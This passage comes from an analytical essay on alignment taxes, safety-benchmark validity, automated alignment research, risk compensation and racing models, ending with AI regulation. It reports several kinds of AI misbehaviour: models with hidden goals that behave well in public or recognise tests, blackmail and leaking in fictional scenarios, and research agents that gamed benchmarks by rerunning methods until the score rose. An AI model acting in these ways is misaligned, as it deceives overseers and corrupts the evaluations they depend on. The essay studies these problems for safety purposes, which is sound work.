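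He also describes how commercial pressure could make things worse by removing visible faults while favouring hidden ones. Companies choose training processes that produce models that behave well with customers. Those models can include ones that exploit their training but don't misbehave in public. A scheming model would have a reason to act like this, although other kinds of model might too.

Tests on today's models offer limited help. Wang and colleagues measured how often models chose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, those with more general knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models. Even a reliable result would describe only behaviour in fictional scenarios, which a model with hidden goals might recognise as tests.

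Companies have done some work on the problem. Anthropic, for example, looked inside Claude Opus 4.6 for signs that it believed someone was testing it. But deliberately misaligned research models are one of the few ways to find out whether a detection method works, and Delaney and Guest had listed them among the areas where companies lacked incentives. This neglect would be expected whether profit or ease of measurement decides what is adopted.

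### Automated alignment researchers

An experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme shows how much easier progress becomes when a good test exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to run AI agents that developed safety training methods. The methods targeted ten failures, including some that customers would pay to remove, such as hallucination and sycophancy, and others that are less commercially valuable to fix, such as power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks.

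Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They could see each other's results and then try again. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

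A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. A geometric mean combined the benchmarks, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved got no credit overall. A separate benchmark that the agents never saw tested whether the improvement carried over.

The best method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on that unseen benchmark. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to develop ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made little difference.

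The capability checks were fairly weak. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly lowered scores on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) or following precise instructions (IFEval). The instruction-following test used only 200 prompts, so a method could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results weren't fully independent, since the runs shared the same prompts, but the methods probably had a positive alignment tax on instruction following, the ability that made InstructGPT popular.

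The target models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers chose those with the most room to improve. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of automated audit, so the result may overstate the model's alignment.

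Chen and colleagues left out tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. These tasks have no benchmark that shows whether a method worked. The researchers also cite an argument that automating research on such tasks can be dangerous, because people may miss the AI's mistakes. Even with clear benchmarks, the agents sometimes cheated. The researchers caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

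These results support the measurement explanation for research progress, since the agents improved both profitable and unprofitable behaviour once they had scores. The results are weaker evidence about adoption, because nobody had to decide whether to put the methods into a product.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark can make progress look easy to measure while measuring the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how many safety benchmarks mostly show how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If $B$ is the table of scores and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, the capability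 score of model $i$ is

$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

If there were only two tests and they were positively correlated, each would have a weight of about 0.71, so a model scoring 1.2 and 0.8 on the common scale would get about 1.4. In the real data, a single score calculated this way accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models.

Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then correlated the rankings. In the table, 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. A higher score on any safety benchmark means safer behaviour.

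| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, judged by expected human preference | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
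| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, MT-Bench looks like another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They found it hard to predict which ones by argument alone, though scores on tests of ethical knowledge tended to rise with capability and scores on tests of ethical behavior did not.

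How a developer calculates a score also matters. The Brier score, used to judge whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

These correlations don't prove that capability caused the safety scores, because the companies that train the most capable models may also spend more on alignment. But among base models, which haven't been through alignment training, MT-Bench and TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at 64.2% and 69.7%, so capability probably explains much of the pattern.

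A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant either. Ren and colleagues think safety researchers should often leave such properties to improve with scale, and they define safety research as work that can be separated empirically from general capability. Adopting that definition would exclude many methods with a negative alignment tax from the field, which would create the bias in the example of the 20 methods.

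### What later work found

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which shares an author with *Safetywashing*, separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest, which fits Greenblatt's experience.

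*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to each other, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One popular bias test includes a question about which of two people who go to the gym is strong, when the passage doesn't give the answer. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning, and accuracy on the test was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. Companies often report this test as their only bias result for a new model.

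Tests with the same safety label also often ranked models differently. Tests that used an AI judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. Refusal and over-refusal were clearly distinct, because models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

Wang and colleagues found a more basic problem in R-Judge, which tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, because 52.7% of the records were unsafe and the scoring gave no direct credit for recognising safe ones. They also warn against relying on small samples of models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the sample was 18 models.

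Suppose a company funds whatever safety work shows better results as models become more capable, and reports the average of four safety benchmarks that all start at 60. Its next model scores 80 on the two benchmarks that track capability and 50 on the other two, which measure resistance to sycophancy and jailbreaks. The average rises to 65, although the model has become more sycophantic and easier to jailbreak. The company could present this as safety progress, and would have little reason to fund work on either problem. Much of the money would go to problems that a larger model might have solved anyway.

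### Where more money would help

If profit decides adoption, developers should eventually fix overselling without outside help, because customers will learn to avoid agents that oversell. Extra money would then do more good if it were spent paying companies to use methods that customers don't value, such as weapons filters. Regulation could have a similar effect by making it costly to leave them out.

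If ease of measurement decides which methods are adopted, funding should go into tests. Paying a company to remove a model's hidden goals would achieve little if neither the buyer nor the company could tell whether it had worked. Once good benchmarks exist, finding methods may be cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. People still had to choose the benchmarks and inspect the questions and the models' answers by hand, and R-Judge shows why that work should be funded too.

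Companies will pay for some of the work on evaluation themselves. Carlsmith points out that poor evaluation holds back the automation of other valuable work as well as alignment research, so developers have a strong commercial reason to improve it. But he worries that the improvements could come too late, or work less well for conceptual alignment research than for science and engineering.

Greenblatt similarly worries that companies might reduce overselling by collecting better grades for the tasks they need to build more capable AI, which would do little for safety research that is harder to judge. He thinks safety researchers should concentrate on cases that are very hard to check, and considers it promising to press companies to put more of their own effort into reducing sloppiness.

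He also made forecasts that could help separate the two explanations. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and about 45% that they would be almost gone. He thought similar faults would very likely persist where experts often disagree about what counts as good work. If overselling disappears only where people can check the results, that would favour the measurement explanation. If it also disappears from work that almost nobody can judge, commercial pressure may be enough, though the disappearance would be hard to confirm.

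## Can cheaper methods make safety competitive?

When customers don't value a safety method, researchers could try to make it cheap or useful enough that companies want it anyway, instead of paying companies to use it. Safety would no longer conflict with competition if they managed this for every important method.

### Why a small tax can lose customers

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines several companies with equally capable pretrained models. If one company aligns its model more thoroughly and this makes the model worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch to a competitor's less aligned model. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be too much, because a company whose product costs 10% more than its competitors' could lose a lot of customers in the long run.

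Suppose a company charges $100 for work that costs it $80 in computing power. A 10% alignment tax raises the cost to $88 and cuts the profit from $20 to $12. The company could charge $108 to keep its old profit, but its customers can get the same work elsewhere for $100.

Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and more people adopted them. Leike pointed out that this was only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

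A company without competitors would still have reasons to avoid the alignment tax. Customers pay less for a weaker model, and the company loses income each day it delays release from people who would have paid for the unaligned one. Competition adds to the pressure unless someone enforces the same alignment standards on every developer. If all developers had to bear the same 10% tax, customers couldn't switch to a cheaper one to avoid it.

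The same pressure favours a method with a negative tax. A competitor that skipped instruction training, for example, would have lost business to InstructGPT. But the pressure also gives a company a reason to use only as much of a method as customers like.

### How much safety the market buys

Developers can usually choose how much of a safety method to apply. Call this amount the dose, $d$, and suppose that the system's usefulness is

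$$U(d) = 10d - d^2$$

The first units of safety make the system more useful, as instruction training did, but later units make it less useful, for example by causing over-refusal. Usefulness rises from 0 with no units of safety to a peak of 25 at five units.

Now suppose that adequate safety takes a dose of 8. Usefulness is then 16, so the total alignment tax is −16, and the safe system is much more useful than the untreated one. A company seeking profit will still stop at 5, because the next three units lower usefulness by 1, 3 and 5. The marginal tax of going from 5 to 8 is therefore 9, and a company that goes to 8 has to compete with others that stopped at 5.

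A negative total tax gives companies a reason not to sell the untreated system, but not a reason to make the system safe enough. AE Studio's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model has this limitation. In the example, any dose between 0 and 10 beats the untreated system, whether or not it makes the system safe enough.

Better methods would help. Replace the 10 in the formula with a number $a$ that measures how good the method is for the product, and let $D$ be the dose that adequate safety takes. Usefulness now peaks at a dose of $a/2$. If that is less than $D$, the cost of going from the peak to adequate safety is

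$$\left(D - \frac{a}{2}\right)^2$$

With $D = 8$, raising $a$ from 10 to 12 moves the company's preferred dose from 5 to 6 and cuts the remaining cost from 9 to 4. The company does more without outside pressure, and less pressure is needed for the rest. The total tax of adequate safety becomes negative once $a$ exceeds 8, but the conflict with profit disappears only when $a$ reaches 16. Researchers who stopped improving the method as soon as its total tax turned negative would have raised $a$ to only about half the value needed to remove that conflict.

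The example assumes that developers can stop wherever they like. If they had to take all eight units or none, they would take all eight, since 16 is better than 0. It therefore matters a great deal whether a method's safety and capability gains are inseparable. RLHF uses separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is closer to the case where developers can choose how much to take.

### Trade-offs that a better method leaves in place

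AE Studio conceded that some trade-offs would remain. Some alignment researchers go further and consider adjustable trade-offs inevitable in any advanced AI system.

Testing before release, for example, roughly follows the curve above. Some testing improves a product because developers learn what is wrong with it. Further testing may find rarer dangers, but it also takes staff, time and computing power away from the next model. Similarly, an agent that waits for a person to check its plans is safer but slower, and one that may act only on plans people understand has fewer plans to choose from. Developers also have to decide how much money and internet access to give an agent, and how cautiously it should interpret laws and customs.

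If every proposal involves a trade-off, that is a poor reason to reject any one of them. The size of the alignment tax matters more. At the extreme, the tax is infinite, meaning that no amount of extra time or money would let a safe system do what an unsafe one can. Even an infinite tax might be tolerable if the safe system could still help with safety research on its successors.

### Paying the tax only on dangerous tasks

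The market argument is weaker if a company can avoid paying the tax on most of its work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes keeping expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If a share $f$ of tasks goes to an agent that costs $m$ times as much as the ordinary one, and tasks otherwise cost the same, the total cost is

$$1 + f(m-1)$$

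times what it would have been. Sending 1% of tasks to an agent that costs ten times as much adds 9%, just below the level that worried Leike. For an agent that costs a hundred times as much, the share has to fall to 0.1% to keep the increase below 10%.

Anthropic's two-stage classifiers already use the same principle. Agents are a harder case because a harmful project can consist of many steps that each look ordinary. If the first check misses a fifth of the dangerous tasks, those tasks go to the ordinary agent, however good the expensive agent is.

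Some dangerous tasks may also matter most to competition. Suppose a company decides that ordinary AI agents are too risky to use for developing its next model. That work might be a small share of what its systems do, but making it ten times as expensive could still put the company behind.

Leike made a similar exception for AI systems that do alignment research, because he thought safety researchers should share their progress instead of competing. He added that if each new generation of AI needs its own alignment work, the tax must not be much higher for the next generation than for the current one, or it will compound.

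### When the required dose changes

*Safety tax functions* plots how much safety a technology needs at each level of capability. For a "once-and-done" problem, the requirement stops rising after someone solves it, but for an ongoing problem it keeps rising with capability. In mixed cases, people solve the main problem but have to keep making a smaller investment forever.

The difference matters for any claim that a method has made safety competitive. In the earlier example with $a = 12$, raising the dose from the most profitable level to the required level of 8 had a cost of 4. If a more capable system needs a dose of 10, the cost rises to 16, even though the method is as good as before.

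The post predicts that the safety requirement for AI will rise and later fall. Early systems about as intelligent as people would have few ways to threaten humanity's survival, because they would struggle to build up independent power and companies could watch for attempts to take control from within. By the time AI is far more intelligent than people, AI systems may have worked out much of how to supervise their successors. The most dangerous period would therefore come in between, when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

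Part of the reason is that AI will automate some kinds of research faster than others. If it automates capabilities research first, systems will become dangerous before safety research can catch up, and the required alignment tax will rise. Automating safety research first would have the opposite effect. The writer thinks capabilities research will probably come first because it has better metrics.

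The writer isn't very confident about this forecast. One commenter doubted that philosophical ability would arrive on time, giving only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligent system trying to do what people wanted would be philosophically competent without a special effort by developers. Even so, the forecast suggests that a method that is profitable for today's chatbots may not be profitable when the required dose is highest. The writer wants people to prepare politically for that period, so that companies and governments can coordinate on accepting a high alignment tax if they have to.

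### Spending cheaper safety on performance

A cheaper safety method may not make systems safer if companies respond by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems with little loss of performance. In this scenario, every company learns about the breakthrough, but a few years later their systems are as risky as before.

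The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets probably lose some, but not all, of their benefit this way. Competition gives AI companies an extra reason to take risks.

Modeling Cooperation bases its explanation on a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and four colleagues. In the model, a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and benefits from that capability if it avoids a disaster. A safety breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance, but it also makes higher performance less risky to pursue.

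Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and a company chooses 10 units, for a risk of 20%. A breakthrough then halves the risk per unit. If the company stays at 10 units, its risk falls to 10%. If it moves to 20 units to keep up with its competitors, its risk returns to 20%.

The result changes if higher performance is too expensive. If nobody can afford more than 12 units, the company's risk after the breakthrough is at most 12%. A reckless company that was already at 12 units cannot increase its performance, so its risk falls from 24% to 12%.

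Cheaper safety may do the most good at the least careful companies, because companies that had been holding back for safety reasons could use a small improvement to go faster. Only a large improvement would reliably make them safer. In some versions of the model, the improvement increases the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions, about how the improvement scales with performance and how the winner is determined in the model.

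Methods with a negative tax are a harder case. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model ignores the possibility that a safety improvement could lead researchers to technologies that raise the limit on performance, which is what supporters of a negative tax are looking for. In the example, a method that halved the risk per unit but raised the limit from 12 units to 18 would let the reckless company reach a risk of 18%. That is still lower than 24%, but the higher limit cancels half of the reduction in risk.

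### The trade-off in equations

A related model makes it possible to see what a negative tax changes. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each company divide its computing power between performance and safety. If it spends $X_p$ on performance and $X_s$ on safety, it achieves

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance, and $s$ is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90% chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the spending is, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the results grow with computing power. The parameter $\theta$ measures the size of the safety tax. When it is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe. When it is zero or negative, there is little or no such tax. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this could happen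 where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by $c$, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

$$c^{\,\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

If $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, consider a company that starts with odds of 9, or a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. With a large tax of $\theta = 2$, quadrupling the computing power the company uses for everything halves the odds to 4.5, which lowers the chance to about 82%. With $\theta = -0.5$, the same expansion raises the odds to about 25, or a 96% chance.

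A negative $\theta$ therefore makes growth safer, but the company still has to divide its computing power. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all the companies:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Safety doesn't appear in this formula. The company still cares about safety, because it would lose the prize and more in a disaster, but each unit of computing power it spends on safety lowers its chance of winning. The same problem arose in the dose example, where the total tax was negative but the tax on the last units of safety was positive.

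In the model, when companies are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, that is, if the alignment tax is large enough. A government could subsidise one company so heavily that the others could barely compete, which would let that company spend freely on safety. But Jensen and colleagues found that smaller subsidies often made the outcome less safe when they went to a company that was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors.

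They computed these results numerically, assuming that safety improves with computing power in the same regular way that performance does. They acknowledged that far less research supports this pattern for safety than for performance.

### How much of the gain might be lost

A more recent model puts figures on risk compensation. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) describes three companies racing through a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, each company uses half of its computing power for capabilities research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan took that figure from another group's worked example and treats it as an illustration.

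Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, they respond by raising the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. With larger improvements, the loss is between a quarter and about a third.

That is a much better result for cheap safety methods than Modeling Cooperation's scenario, in which competition cancels the entire benefit. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. *Notes on risk compensation* uses AI as its main example but doesn't say whether the effect is large or small for AI.

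Gan also leaves income from customers out of the companies' final payoff to isolate the incentive to develop faster. A safety method that improved sales would therefore give a company no direct advantage in this model. The results apply to methods that make safety research cheaper or more productive, and only indirectly to methods that make a product more attractive.

### Who paid in 2026, and under what pressure

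Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives two reasons why a developer might make only limited sacrifices for safety. It may care about the risks as much as safety researchers do but be rushing because a competitor is close behind. Or it may care less, and make some sacrifices because others pressure it.

A developer in a hurry will buy whatever reduces risk most for a given cost, so cheaper methods lead directly to more safety. The same can happen when a company acts under pressure, if the people pressuring it understand the risks and can choose the measures, as when valued employees might otherwise quit. But a company responding to regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them. It could then pass over a cheap and effective method for a worse one that is easier to explain or verify.

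Companies have paid for safety that customers didn't ask for. Anthropic did so with its first constitutional classifiers, perhaps to avoid a scandal, and OpenAI did so with its extra monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also paused a major training run over cyber risks, which lost it time as well as money. But OpenAI was responding to an actual failure, so its response doesn't show that it would accept the same losses indefinitely while its competitors didn't.

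On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. According to Gan, it has four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of a company's models;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results.

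The companies would pay for all this themselves, under political pressure but without legal penalties. The accord is voluntary, though it says it may make sense to put the steps into law over time. OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators resemble the third layer.

Audits could lead companies to spend more on safety, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model suggests that such a limit could reduce the risk of catastrophe much further. When all companies in the model raise the safety share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, they also race faster, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on capabilities research, the risk falls to about 4%.

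### One careful company or a common rule

The gap between those figures comes mostly from the reward for finishing first. In Gan's model, a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated risk by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, $\kappa$ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's chance of winning, and $\pi$ is the share of the total reward that depends on winning. With three companies, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 7.5\%$ and $\pi = 0.5$, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Companies deciding together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, since they would count the whole risk and none of them would fall behind.

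Restraint by one company achieves much less than restraint by all three. If one company almost stops capabilities research, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three follow the same rule, the risk falls to about 6%, and the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. Gan chose the value of $\kappa$ that makes companies spend half their computing power on research, so the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard. In a version that starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the reward for winning explains less of the difference.

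In the model, each company would race harder if there were more companies. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also conclude in a working paper that competition can favour speed over safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

The one other way Gan finds to slow the race is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so the reward for speed would disappear. But companies publish late and keep some research private, and immediate publication would also give their findings to foreign competitors.

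### What a law would have to do

A law could impose the same cost on every large developer, which would meet Leike's condition that someone enforce common standards. Companies that tried to arrange this among themselves might violate competition law. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns. He distinguishes agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting the first kind from competition law would be harmless.

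Writing the law would also be difficult. A writer at Redwood Research points out that legislators have to choose particular measures in advance, favour those that outsiders can verify, and get them past company lobbying. A limit on each company's total risk would be more efficient, because companies could look for the cheapest way to meet it, and better methods would spread without a change in the law. But he doubts such a limit would work. He expects companies to impose a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed this would take far more drastic action than setting a limit. He would therefore suspect that any official assessment below the limit was wrong.

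Since these rules depend on inspection, some people argue that safety researchers should focus less on making methods cheap and more on making them easy to check. A company can weaken a cheap safeguard if nobody can see its setting. The reply is that cost still affects how many companies cheat, just as more people would try to evade an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax under the same enforcement.

The dose example shows how better methods and inspection work together. A company that secretly stops at a dose of 5 saves 9 units of usefulness. If the penalty for being caught is worth 20 units, the company gains by cheating unless its chance of being caught is above 45%. With the better method, cheating saves only 4 units, so a 20% chance is enough to deter the company. An inspector who catches 30% of cheats would therefore be an effective deterrent only with the better method.
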